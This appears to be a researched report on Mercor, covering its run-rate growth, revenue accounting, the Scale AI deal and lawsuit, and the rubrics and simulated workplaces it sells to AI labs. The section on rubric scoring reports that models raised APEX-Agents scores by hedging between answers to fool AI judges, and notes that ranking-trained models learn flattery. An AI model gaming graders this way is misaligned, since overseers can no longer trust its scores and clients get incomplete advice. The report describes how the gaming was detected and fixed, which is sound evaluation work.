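# Mercor's revenue growth from a $500 million to a $2 billion run rate, 2025–2026

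## What Mercor sells and what its run rate measures

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers, engineers and other experts as contractors and sells their work to AI developers, who use it to train and test their models. Its annualized revenue was $500 million in September 2025, $1 billion in early 2026 and $2 billion in June 2026. Chief executive Brendan Foody said the increase from $1 billion to $2 billion took four months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

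The $2 billion run rate is a single month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and most of it goes to the contractors. Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

### From hiring out engineers to training AI models

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in January 2023, as 19-year-old university students who had been on the same high school debate team in San Jose, according to Contrary Research. Their idea, which came from a hackathon in São Paulo, was that companies would pay for skilled engineers abroad if someone else found them and handled the logistics. In the first deal, a client agreed to pay $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor passed roughly 70%, or about $350, on to the developer and kept the rest as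 a service fee (Roytburg, 2025, *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire*).

The founders at first matched developers in India with American startups by hand, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets. Mercor hired the developers out by the hour, Quinn recalls in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, published on the website of Felicis, a Mercor investor. Within nine months the business had a run rate of $1 million. By mid-2023 the manual process could not keep up, so the founders built software to interview candidates.

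In 2024 and 2025, Mercor found a much larger use for that software and the pool of people who had passed through it. AI labs (companies that train their own general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) needed experts for post-training. A language model first learns from a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer gives it expert answers to imitate, has people judge which of its answers are better, and sets it scored practice tasks. Anyone writing or judging an answer about a tax return or a diagnosis has to know the field.

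If a lab wants physicians to rank competing diagnoses from its model, Mercor lists the position on its platform. Each applicant sits a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which goes through their résumé and asks follow-up questions. Contrary Research reports that applicants can retake the interview up to three times and that some roles add a written exercise. A physician who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning does not have to retake it for other compatible roles. After an identity check, a background check and some paperwork, the physician starts logging hours, often under a weekly cap. Mercor pays the physician and bills the lab at a higher rate. Labs also buy rubrics, which are written grading criteria, and simulated workplaces where a model can practise.

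The physician has no employment contract with anyone in this arrangement. Mercor tells its contractors that they work as independent contractors in every engagement on its platform and that it cannot convert an engagement into a permanent job. A 2024 copy of Mercor's *Terms of service* also bars workers from taking work, paid or unpaid, with any client Mercor has introduced to them, during the engagement and for two years after it. The clause protects the mark-up because a lab cannot easily keep using an expert it likes without Mercor.

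Contrary Research gives a figure of about 35% for February 2024, but uses it in one place for Mercor's mark-up on the contractor's pay and in another for Mercor's share of the bill. Average pay on the platform was $85 an hour in October 2025. If Mercor adds 35% to that, the lab pays about $115 and Mercor keeps $30, or 26% of the bill. If Mercor keeps 35% of the bill, the lab pays about $131 and Mercor keeps $46.

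### Run rate, gross revenue, net revenue and gross margin

Gross revenue is everything customers pay Mercor, and net revenue is what remains after Mercor pays its contractors. In the first deal, weekly gross revenue was $500 and net revenue was $150. Gross margin is the share of gross revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the work. Those costs are mostly contractor pay, so the margin on the first deal was about 30%. Any other direct costs, such as payment processing fees, would lower it slightly.

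A run rate, or annualized revenue, usually means one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, according to The Information's coverage of an early Mercor announcement. It can be calculated from gross or net revenue, and Mercor's headline figures are gross.

Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, puts the contractors' share at 60–70% of gross revenue in its profile *Mercor*. At that share, a gross run rate of $2 billion breaks down as follows.

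| | In one month | Multiplied by twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | $167 million | $2 billion |
| Paid to contractors (60–70%) | $100–117 million | $1.2–1.4 billion |
| Net revenue | $50–67 million | $600–800 million |

Out of the $50–67 million Mercor still has to pay its own staff, its computing bills and its offices before it makes any profit.

Multiplying a month's revenue by twelve assumes that the next eleven months will resemble it. This is often reasonable for a company that sells software subscriptions. Customers typically sign for a year and face hefty fees if they leave early, as Stephanie Palazzolo explains in The Information, so the company can predict much of next month's revenue from last month's. The usual measure for such companies is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is the past month's subscription revenue times twelve. Palazzolo notes in another column for The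 Information that even ARR makes revenue look bigger than it is, because the company has not yet booked the money. She has also reported on AI startups that counted one-off consulting fees as recurring, and on others whose customers could cancel at any time without a fee.

Mercor charges mainly for hours worked on temporary projects. Sacra's *Mercor Revenue Linked to Training Cycles* argues that billing jumps when a lab starts a new push on reasoning, and can drop just as quickly when the lab pauses a training run, changes its priorities or renegotiates the price. A single project can have a large effect on the run rate. Sacra's profile of Mercor mentions some with more than 5,000 contractors. If 5,000 people each work an assumed 20 hours a week and the lab pays $50 an hour, the project brings in $5 million a week. A full month at that level adds roughly $260 million to the run rate. That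 amount drops out when the project ends, unless another project replaces it.

"ARR" is therefore a loose label for Mercor's figures, although a common one. Contrary Research uses it throughout its profile and in one place spells it out as "annual revenue run rate", without the word "recurring". Demand may still be lasting, since labs could return month after month without a subscription. Mercor also does not disclose its pricing, so its contracts could include minimum purchases that outsiders do not know about. But a run rate alone cannot show whether revenue recurs, because repeat orders and one-off orders of the same value produce the same number.

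### When an intermediary may book the full payment

If a lab pays Mercor $100 and Mercor passes $65 to a contractor, Mercor's revenue could be $100 or $35 under American accounting rules, depending on what it has promised the lab. Deloitte's *10.1 General Considerations*, a guide to the revenue standard ASC 606, explains that a principal provides the service itself and records the full amount the customer pays, while an agent arranges for someone else to provide the service and records only the fee it keeps.

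To decide whether it is a principal or an agent, a company identifies the specific service the customer is buying and asks whether it controls that service before the customer receives it. Control means being able to direct the service's use and obtain substantially all of its remaining benefits. FASB (2016), the board that writes the American standards, confirmed that a principal may hire a subcontractor to do some or all of the work and still record the gross amount. A builder who promises a house with working lights and hires an electrician to wire it is a principal, while a website that connects the homeowner with an electrician for a commission is an agent.

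Borderline cases require judgment. Kala's *How to Determine Principal vs Agent Considerations for RevRec* lists three indicators of control: who is responsible for fulfilling the order, who carries the inventory risk, and who sets the price. Deloitte stresses that companies should not treat these indicators as a checklist and must assess each distinct service separately. A company can therefore be a principal for part of a contract and an agent for the rest.

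Several features of Mercor's business suggest that it acts as a principal. It chooses and screens the experts, signs contracts with them in its own name, and charges the lab a marked-up rate. But some projects give contractors access to the client's own tools, and if the lab directs the work from day to day, an auditor might question whether Mercor ever controls the service. It would also matter whether Mercor has to pay the expert when a lab rejects the result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission raised a similar question in January 2024, according to RevenueHub, when it asked GMTech, a subscription-based AI platform, to explain why it recorded gross revenue on contracts that outside providers helped to fulfil.

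RevenueHub notes that the choice is unlikely to change net income but can greatly change revenue and gross margin. In the example above, a principal reports revenue of $100 and a gross margin of 35%, while an agent with the same customer, contractor and cash reports revenue of $35 and, with no other direct costs, a gross margin of 100%.

The two measures differ widely at Upwork, a listed marketplace for freelance work. Upwork says its clients spent $4.03 billion through the platform in 2025. Its audited revenue was $787.8 million, about a fifth of that, and most of it came from fees charged to freelancers and clients. Upwork's gross margin was 78% of revenue, far higher than Mercor could report on gross revenue. But its gross profit was only 15% of client spending, about half the share that Sacra's figures imply for Mercor. A fair comparison between Mercor and such a marketplace has to measure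 both on the same basis.

Mercor has not publicly disclosed which treatment its books follow. The phrase "gross revenue" in its financial documents does not show which one it uses, because an agent can also track its customers' total spending and show that figure to investors.

### Where Mercor's figures come from

Mercor is a private company and does not publish accounts. Some of the best-known revenue figures come from its chief executive, Foody, who wrote on X, for example, that Mercor had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, up from $1 million eleven months earlier. Foody has access to the actual numbers, but he also chooses which month's figure to announce and when to give none. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion but gave no revenue figure.

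Other numbers reach the press through unnamed people who know the finances, as is common across the industry. The Information cited two such people when it reported that Handshake, a rival that began as a job site for college graduates, had reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualized revenue from AI training. That figure is at least gross and annualized, like Mercor's, so the two companies can reasonably be compared.

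The financial documents behind the $614 million deserve more weight because they cover six full months, while a run rate covers one, and they separate revenue from makers of AI models from other revenue. Journalists have also seen Mercor's fundraising materials. The Information quotes a memo on the founders' time as high school debaters: "Not surprisingly, they were national champions." Such a memo is meant to sell shares, so its forecasts need more caution than totals for completed months.

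Errors also occur when one outlet retells another's story. The Information reported that the $614 million from the first half of 2026 was 70% more than Mercor's revenue in all of 2025. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, summarized the same documents for Chinese readers and called the 70% a year-on-year increase. A year-on-year comparison would use the first half of 2025, when Mercor was much smaller, and would show an increase far greater than 70%.

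## How Mercor reached $500 million by September 2025

### From Scale AI's supplier to its competitor

In early 2024, when Mercor was still a highly automated staffing agency, Scale AI asked it for 1,200 software engineers. Scale, then valued at nearly $14 billion, was one of the few well-known sellers of AI training data. It had built its business on hundreds of thousands of people around the world who labelled data for self-driving cars, online shops and chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and others now wanted their chatbots to write code, so Scale needed people who could program, according to The Verge's *Feeding the machine*.

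Some of the engineers Mercor recruited for the order complained about missed pay. Scale had a reputation among data workers for chaotic management of its platform, and it faces a lawsuit in California over alleged wage theft. Foody had already heard that demand for specialized data work was growing, and decided to sell directly to AI developers rather than through Scale.

A meeting with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed Mercor's course, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing companies in history*. TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025) summarizes an interview in which Foody said the first project he remembers well was finding 25 Olympiad medalists in 24 hours for labs that wanted their models to get better at competition mathematics.

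Other recruiting companies moved into training data both before and after Mercor. Turing, which also began as a staffing agency, did so after OpenAI approached it in 2022. Data vendors asked Handshake for experts in 2024, much as Scale had asked Mercor, and Handshake began selling to labs itself in early 2025. The labs' need for skilled people therefore extended beyond one vendor's order.

### The run rate from $1 million to $500 million

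Mercor's run rate first reached $1 million in 2023 and was apparently still near that level in April 2024. Foody wrote on X that it had grown from $1 million to $100 million in eleven months, and SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025), citing TechCrunch, dates the $100 million to March 2025.

Between those two points, Contrary Research reports a run rate in the tens of millions by September 2024 and $75 million by February 2025. The February figure is plausible. Foody said in February that he expected $7 million in revenue that month, or $84 million annualized, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Led by 21-Year-Old Thiel Fellow Lands $2 Billion Valuation* (2025). The $75 million figure may be based on January's revenue.

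Mercor's revenue run rate was over $450 million by around September 10, 2025. Within days, Foody announced that it had reached $500 million. 20VC's *Mercor CEO & Co-Founder, Brendan Foody* (2025), the page for a podcast interview posted on September 15, gives the same figure.

| Date | Run rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 million | Roytburg |
| April 2024 | about $1 million | Foody's post, reported by The Information |
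| September 2024 | tens of millions | Contrary Research |
| February 2025 | $75 million | Contrary Research |
| March 2025 | $100 million | SiliconANGLE |
| June 2025 | about $125 million | Worked back from Foody's remark to 20VC that Mercor had quadrupled since the Scale deal |
| August 2025 | about $400 million | Lenny's Newsletter, which gives "16 months", counted here from April 2024 |
| Early September 2025 | over $450 million | SiliconANGLE |
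| Mid-September 2025 | $500 million | 20VC |

Contrary Research dates the $450 million figure to Mercor's October 2025 fundraising, a month after Foody announced $500 million. The $450 million figure was already circulating in early September, so it was probably out of date by October.

The growth rates for the winter of 2024–25 do not quite agree either. Foody told KTVU that Mercor had recently passed $100 million and had grown by an average of 59% a month for six months (*3 Bay Area high school friends and college drop-outs*). Growing 59% a month for six months multiplies revenue by 16, which would put the run rate at about $6 million in September 2024. If it was already $20 million by then, growth to March averaged about 31% a month. Some of the difference may arise because a simple average of uneven monthly rates can be higher than the compound rate.

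### The claim of 17 months

Foody's best-known claim is that Mercor went from $1 million to $500 million in 17 months. That matches the dates, April 2024 to September 2025, and works out to growth of about 44% a month.

TBPN Digest describes the 17 months as the time Mercor had been working with AI labs, so the figure leaves out more than a year of earlier recruiting for startups. Mercor reached $500 million about 32 months after its founding in January 2023.

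Foody used the figure to call Mercor "the fastest growing company of all time". Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, previously held that title and reached $500 million about 30 months after launch, according to Contrary Research. Mercor took slightly longer from its own launch. Selling to AI labs was arguably a new business for Mercor, but it started with working interview software, a large pool of applicants and a run rate of $1 million, which a new company would not have had.

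Mercor also pays a large share of each sale to contractors, whereas Anysphere sells software and has no comparable expense. Mercor's $500 million run rate was gross, and Sacra's estimate of the contractors' share implies a net run rate of $150–200 million.

Both podcast pages omit "run rate" and say that Mercor grew to $500 million "in revenue", but it had not earned that much. The half-year figures reported by The Information imply revenue of about $361 million for all of 2025 ($614 million divided by 1.7). Interpolating between the known run rates gives roughly $135–165 million for January to September. That would leave about $200 million for the last three months, at well above September's $42 million a month. The annual total is therefore compatible with the September run rate, but it cannot confirm the revenue for any single month.

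Neither podcast is a disinterested source. 20VC is also an investment firm and says it owns shares in Mercor, and Lenny's Newsletter discloses that its host may have invested in companies he discusses.

### A $6 million profit in the first half of 2025

Mercor made a profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025, according to Contrary Research and Sacra. Foody had told Bloomberg in February that he expected to make $1 million that month. The half-year profit also averages $1 million a month, so profit seems to have stayed roughly level while revenue rose.

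The same month-by-month estimate puts gross revenue for the half-year at $50–65 million. The $6 million profit would then be 9–12% of gross revenue, compared with the 14% Foody expected in February, and roughly 25–40% of net revenue. That somewhat supports Foody's description of the company on KTVU as "extremely profitable", though neither Contrary Research nor Sacra explains which costs the profit figure excludes.

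Mercor hired much faster than planned, which may explain why profit did not keep up. It had 75 employees in February, and Foody expected 100 by the end of the year, but by September it had 250 full-time employees in the United States, India, Latin America and the United Kingdom.

### Meta buys 49% of Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing Scale at roughly $29 billion. Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and several other senior staff. Scale's other large customers were building models that competed with Meta's, and they doubted that Scale could remain a neutral supplier.

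Google, the largest of these customers, accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024, or about 17%, Verdict reported. It had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025 but now intended to leave, according to a Reuters report carried in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Google held talks with several of Scale's rivals that week.

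On June 16, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, expected the company to keep using Scale. Two days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out the work. But the spokesperson said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Its Work With Scale AI After Meta Deal* (2025) that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI had begun reducing its reliance on Scale before the deal because it wanted more specialized providers. Mercor might well have gained from that search even without the Meta deal.

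Contrary Research writes that Google and OpenAI severed their relationships with Scale, but Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said in September that the company was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Scale later told The Verge that its data business had grown every month since Meta's investment.

### How much of Mercor's growth came from Scale's customers

Several suppliers reported a surge in demand after the deal. Demand at Handshake tripled overnight, and The Verge also describes a jump at Turing and at Labelbox, which sells annotation software and expert labor. According to ARPU, Labelbox's chief executive expected "hundreds of millions of new revenue" from customers leaving Scale, and many labs were also trying to build their own expert teams.

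Mercor's founders acknowledged their luck. Hiremath said a startup rarely sees its biggest competitor get "torpedoed overnight", and Foody told 20VC that Mercor had quadrupled since the deal. None of this coverage identifies a contract that moved from Scale to Mercor, so the size of the deal's effect on Mercor has to be estimated.

Mercor's run rate rose by $400 million between March and September 2025. If it had quadrupled since the Scale deal in June, it was about $125 million at the time of the deal. Growth would then have slowed to about 8% a month in the spring and jumped to 59% a month over the summer. At the spring pace, the run rate would have reached only about $156 million by September. The Scale deal is an obvious candidate to explain the other $344 million or so of the increase.

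That calculation depends heavily on one rounded remark. Steady growth from $100 million in March to $500 million in September would have been 31% a month, no faster than the more cautious estimate for the previous winter. The run rate would have reached about $224 million in June without anything unusual happening that month. But it would then have only slightly more than doubled after the deal, which is hard to reconcile with what Foody said.

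Work that left Scale could explain roughly half of Mercor's $400 million increase at most. Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale, but Mercor almost certainly won only part of that, since other suppliers gained too and Google was still a Scale customer in September. A third of Google's budget would have added about $67 million to Mercor's run rate, or one-sixth of the increase. OpenAI's account was too small to make up the difference.

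Total spending on training data was also rising. The Verge cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that labs would spend over $10 billion on it in 2025, about fifty times Google's planned budget for Scale. If customers had only been moving existing work from Scale to its competitors, Scale's data business should have shrunk, but Scale says it grew.

Work taken directly from Scale therefore probably explains well under half of the increase. The deal may have done more for Mercor indirectly, because labs were ordering more expert work that summer and several were wary of giving it to Scale for some months. Google's $200 million budget, set before the deal, would not include those new orders. New orders that went to Mercor instead of Scale could explain the sudden acceleration in Foody's figures, but labs do not publish what they would otherwise have bought from Scale.

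### Scale's trade-secret lawsuit

On September 3, 2025, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, in federal court in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal (2025), Scale alleged that Ling downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other confidential files to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor, and that he met Foody while still working at Scale.

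Some of the documents concerned a large customer. Scale said Mercor's lawyer had conceded that the files were still on Ling's drive and that Ling was working on that customer's account at Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Mercor co-founder Midha replied that the company had hired many people from Scale but had no interest in Scale's trade secrets and had never accessed the drive. Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy the files, but Scale objected that this would destroy key evidence.

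Scale's complaint calls Mercor a "small and new competitor" that wanted to avoid the time and cost of developing its own strategies. Mercor was new, but a week after the complaint its reported run rate was more than half of Scale's 2024 revenue. Ling joined in August, when the run rate was already around $400 million, so his work at Mercor can explain little of the growth up to September, even if Scale's allegations are true.

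The suit was still pending when The Verge wrote about it in December 2025. Law360's case page, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), lists coverage of the filing but none of a ruling or settlement, and the outcome is not publicly known.

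## What AI labs buy from Mercor's experts

AI labs buy four main kinds of work from Mercor's experts: model answers, rankings of competing answers, rubrics, and reinforcement learning environments. All four put professional knowledge into a form labs can use in post-training. Rubrics and environments in particular take many hours of skilled work, which helps explain how a handful of labs can spend so much.

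### Model answers and rankings

A model answer is a complete example of the response a lab wants its model to give. If the question is whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit, a lawyer writes out the full analysis, including any exceptions. The lab then trains its model on the question and answer, which makes the model more likely to produce similar text in reply to similar questions. This is called supervised fine-tuning. Contrary Research notes that the work ranges from specialist tasks, such as legal analyses and financial models, to general ones, such as summaries and everyday conversation.

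To produce a ranking, the expert orders several of the model's answers to one prompt from best to worst. A physician ranking diagnoses may also mark which one has the best clinical reasoning and which would be clearest to the patient. People can't rank every answer a model gives during training, so the lab uses the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The lab then trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave ChatGPT its humanlike fluency, according to *Feeding the machine*.

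A ranking records which answer the physician preferred but not why. Models trained on rankings can learn superficial tricks such as complimenting the user, and even when experts do the ranking, the answers often just sound more expert. Labs still buy rankings. Edwin Chen, who founded the rival supplier Surge AI, says in *Feeding the machine* that demand is "always increasing" and that the old and new types of data almost complement each other. If so, rubrics and environments have added to the labs' spending rather than simply replacing earlier purchases. However, Chen sells all of these products.

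### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of statements about an answer that a grader can mark true or false. OpenAI has published one for a question about an unresponsive neighbor. The model earns credit if its answer includes checking for a pulse, finding a defibrillator and performing CPR. The rubric has 16 more criteria.

To train on a rubric, the lab has its model attempt the task several times. Another AI model, usually called a judge, checks each attempt against every criterion, and the training software turns the results into a score. Training then makes the model more likely to work the way it did in its higher-scoring attempts. In a training run described in Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), the model made 16 attempts at each task.

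The expert writes the rubric only once, but writing it is slow. *Feeding the machine* reports that, according to people who do this work, spending ten hours or more on a single rubric is not unusual. Labs also need a great many rubrics. Foody said that work on consulting rubrics would start by listing every industry a consulting firm serves, then every type of consulting it does in each industry, then every type of report. Assumed figures of 20 industries, 10 types of consulting and 10 types of report would give 2,000 categories, which would require 2,000 rubrics even with only one per category.

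People in the data industry say labs order tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. Suppose a lab orders 50,000 and each takes ten hours. At Mercor's average pay of $85 an hour, the experts would earn $42.5 million. If that is 60–70% of the bill, as Sacra estimates, the lab would pay $61–71 million. Labs use several suppliers and many rubrics must take less than ten hours, so this is only a guide to the scale. But even a share of one such order would be significant for a company with gross revenue of $614 million in six months.

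### Reinforcement learning environments

Some of the simulated workplaces used to train models imitate commercial products such as DoorDash or Salesforce, and others resemble the internal systems of a particular kind of business. Experts supply the files, tasks and grading criteria that make the simulations realistic.

Mercor calls its simulated companies "worlds". Each contains dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, along with email and chat. The training software opens a fresh copy of the world for every attempt. The model reads files, runs calculations and sends commands to the programs until it finishes. A grader checks the result and passes the score back to the training software. Many tasks can share one world, which spreads the cost of building it.

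Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They report that math and coding environments came first, but office work is now a major growth area. They also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, more than twice Mercor's run rate at the time. Anthropic may not have spent that much, and many startups were competing for the money, but the figure shows how large a single customer's demand could become.

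### One task from order to delivery

Labs keep their orders confidential, but Mercor has published how it builds its own benchmarks, which are tests that compare models from different developers. Mercor also sells training tasks in the same format as one of these benchmarks, so it probably uses similar methods for paid orders.

Suppose a lab notices that its model overlooks amendments when reviewing contracts, and orders several hundred contract-review tasks. Mercor first has to find lawyers who can write them. For its first benchmark, the AI Productivity Index (APEX), candidates had a 30–45 minute interview. Those who did well took a paid one- to two-hour test in writing prompts and rubrics (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, 2025).

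A lawyer then writes the prompt, assembles the files and makes up any document that is not freely available. A reviewer, usually someone who has already done well as a contributor, approves the prompt, returns it for changes or drops it. The lawyer writes the rubric only after approval, and the reviewer checks that too. Contributors started 300 prompts for APEX, and reviewers approved 200.

The lawyer may also try the task on existing models. Contributors to APEX-Agents, a later benchmark set in simulated workplaces, could run a draft task on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise it based on the answers (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). They also wrote a correct answer to every task and graded it against the rubric, which exposes criteria that even a good answer would fail.

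As a final check, Mercor had experts do 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, using only experts who had not worked on the task before. About one in ten tasks had a minor fault, such as an error in the prompt or rubric, and Mercor then made the same corrections across the rest of the set. The experts had estimated that these 96 tasks would take 1.70 hours on average, but they took 1.37.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

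The rubric below is invented. A hospital wants to leave a software contract that renews on January 1, 2027. The contract requires 60 days' notice, but a later amendment raises this to 90.

| Criterion | Weight | True of the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| States that the 90-day notice period applies | 5 | Yes |
| Gives October 3, 2026 as the last day for notice | 4 | Yes |
| Warns of the $40,000 fee for exporting the hospital's data | 3 | No |
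| States that notice by email is not valid | 3 | Yes |
| Cites a clause that is not in the contract | −5 | No |

The negative weight marks an error the answer should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that turns such a list into a training score between 0 and 1. Ignoring minus signs, it adds the weights of the good criteria the answer meets and the errors it avoids, then divides by the total of all the weights.

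This answer earns 12 points (5 + 4 + 3) for the criteria it meets and 5 for not inventing a clause, for a total of 17 out of 20, or 0.85. If it had invented a clause, it would have scored 12 out of 20, or 0.60. A blank page would score 5 out of 20, or 0.25, because it doesn't invent a clause either.

The same answer would score differently under other rules. APEX has no negative criteria and counts all criteria equally, so the answer would score three out of four, or 75%. APEX-Agents passes a task only if the answer meets every criterion, so this answer would fail. That is closer to how a client would judge the answer, since advice that leaves out a $40,000 fee is incomplete. But Vidgen and colleagues point out that the percentage of criteria met can be more useful for training, because it rewards partial progress.

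AI judges do most of the grading. For APEX, Mercor had three models grade every criterion separately and used the majority grade, which matched the experts' grades 89% of the time. Agreement ranged from 84.3% in law to 94.5% in consulting. Nobody had reviewed the expert grades, so some of the disagreements may be the experts' mistakes. The single judge in APEX-Agents agreed with human graders on 98.5% of 747 grades.

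Models can still fool a judge by hedging. In the hospital example, a model could write that the deadline is either October 3 or November 2, depending on which notice period applies. A judge that only looks for the October date would mark the criterion as met, even though the client would not know the deadline. In July 2026 Mercor discovered that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores this way (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*). Mercor had its experts audit the tasks three times to make sure that each had one clear answer, and introduced a new judge that gives no credit for hedging. The new judge also wrongly fails correct work more often (8.0% of criteria, compared with 5.3% before).

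Barber and Denain's interviewees also named this kind of gaming as a top concern and said that preventing it takes many rounds of revision. As models become more capable, experts therefore have to repair old tasks as well as write new ones.

### Why code needs tests and law needs expert criteria

A programmer can check code by running it. For example, an automated test can run a function that totals invoices on some sample invoices and compare the results with the correct totals. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats such a test as the simplest rubric, with a single criterion that is either met or not. Models can practise against tests millions of times without a human grader, which is one reason they improved at coding so quickly.

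No such test exists for a legal brief or a consulting report, because its quality depends on the client, the purpose and the audience. Some financial tasks do end in one number, and the investment banking tasks in APEX-Agents have only 2.93 criteria on average, against 4.57 in law. One APEX-Agents task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. But its prompt also has to specify which share price and earnings figure to use, and it takes someone who knows the work to choose them.

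Software tasks also need experts, even when automated tests can check the results. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark that Mercor built with Cognition, the maker of the Devin coding agent. In half of its 200 tasks, the model has to find and repair a fault in a running system, and automated tests check whether the repair works. To build these tasks, engineers took real bugs from public software projects and wrote the logs that such a system would produce, with 500–1,000 lines of normal operation and 10–20 lines showing symptoms of the bug.

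Tests and rubrics can also work together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study that used tests for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either method alone.

Suppliers say that demand is highest in fields that are economically valuable and have answers that are fairly easy to check. *Feeding the machine* lists software engineering as the largest, followed by finance and consulting. Law is also popular, although legal work has proved harder to check.

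The finance and law know-how that labs want is mostly inside banks and law firms. Foody told a conference in October 2025 that labs were turning to former senior employees of such firms instead of signing expensive contracts for the firms' data, as Zeff (2025) reports in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. A bank has good reason to refuse a lab, because its files contain clients' secrets and a model trained on them could help competitors do the same work more cheaply.

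A former banker cannot hand over those files but can show how a banker would approach a similar deal. Experts based the APEX-Agents worlds on projects from their own careers, and 22 of the 33 worlds use only fictional companies. It may be hard to separate a banker's general skill from a former employer's confidential methods.

### The work behind Mercor's benchmarks

Mercor's benchmarks are the clearest public evidence of how much labor this kind of data needs. The first version of APEX had 200 cases in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine. Each would take a professional one to eight hours, with an average of 3.5. The rubrics had 5,818 criteria in total, an average of 29 per case. Medicine had the most, and its criteria often refer to specific guidelines and regulations. Contrary Research says about 100 experts took part. Fennelly and colleagues count 76 who contributed at least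 one case, so the higher number may include people who only reviewed cases.

APEX-Agents needed 256 experts. To build a world, a team of them took roles such as partner and analyst and spent 5–10 days on an invented project, with one expert playing the client. They emailed each other, did research and made the spreadsheets and slides the project required, producing an average of 166 files per world. A team of five working eight hours a day would spend 200–400 hours on one world before anyone wrote a task for it.

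Models have since scored much higher on all three benchmarks. The table compares the best scores in the original papers with the leading scores in late November 2026, listed in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

| Benchmark | Best score in the original paper | Leader in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| APEX, now called APEX-1 | GPT-5, 64.2% | Gemini 4 Argon, 81.1% |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 3 Flash, 24.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 84.2% |
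| APEX-SWE | Claude Opus 4.6, 40.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, 67.6% |

Mercor has changed some of the tasks, so the scores are not strictly comparable over time. APEX-1 now has 400 tasks and APEX-Agents has 240, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*. But the best score on the revised APEX-Agents rose from 68.6% in early September to 84.2% in November, so models are still improving quickly.

A model with a high score may still be unable to replace a professional. Fennelly and colleagues warn that an answer meeting 60% of the criteria may be worth nothing to a client. It matters more for Mercor's revenue that tasks lose value as models learn to solve them. A model learns little from practising a task it already passes on every attempt, so a lab that wants further progress has to order harder tasks. Labs therefore have a reason to keep buying even without a subscription, as long as they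 believe the data works.

The benchmarks also help Mercor sell training data. They show labs where their models are weak, and Mercor offers data for the same kinds of work. Scale follows the same strategy, according to its head of research.

### Evidence that expert data improves models

Mercor has published several experiments in which its data improved a model. It ran them with partners and used open-weight models, which anyone can download and train.

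The first partner was Applied Compute, a company that trains AI agents for businesses. It trained the Chinese model GLM-4.6 on 874 of Mercor's tasks, none of which appear in APEX-Agents. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that the model's pass rate on APEX-Agents nearly doubled from 3.8% after training. The rate tripled in corporate law, but the model still failed more than nine in ten tasks overall.

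One task was to determine whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with US tax law. Before training, the model assumed that the payments matched each shareholder's stake and wrongly concluded, in a professional-looking memo, that the company had substantially complied. After training, it read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the payments with short programs and found that the company had overpaid one shareholder in two years. Mercor picked this example, so it may be more impressive than most.

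In February 2026 Applied Compute used almost 2,000 tasks to train a newer model, GLM-4.7. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* that the trained model rose from 17th to 4th place on APEX-Agents by average share of criteria met, and took first place in corporate law with a pass rate of 26.6%. After training, the model ran its own code in 98% of attempts, up from 19%, and needed 43 steps per task, down from 72. Its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning did not fall significantly.

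This does not show how much doubling the number of tasks helped, because the starting model had also changed. Mercor also tested the original and trained models with different agent software. Foody and colleagues say the software used for the original model often gives better results, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

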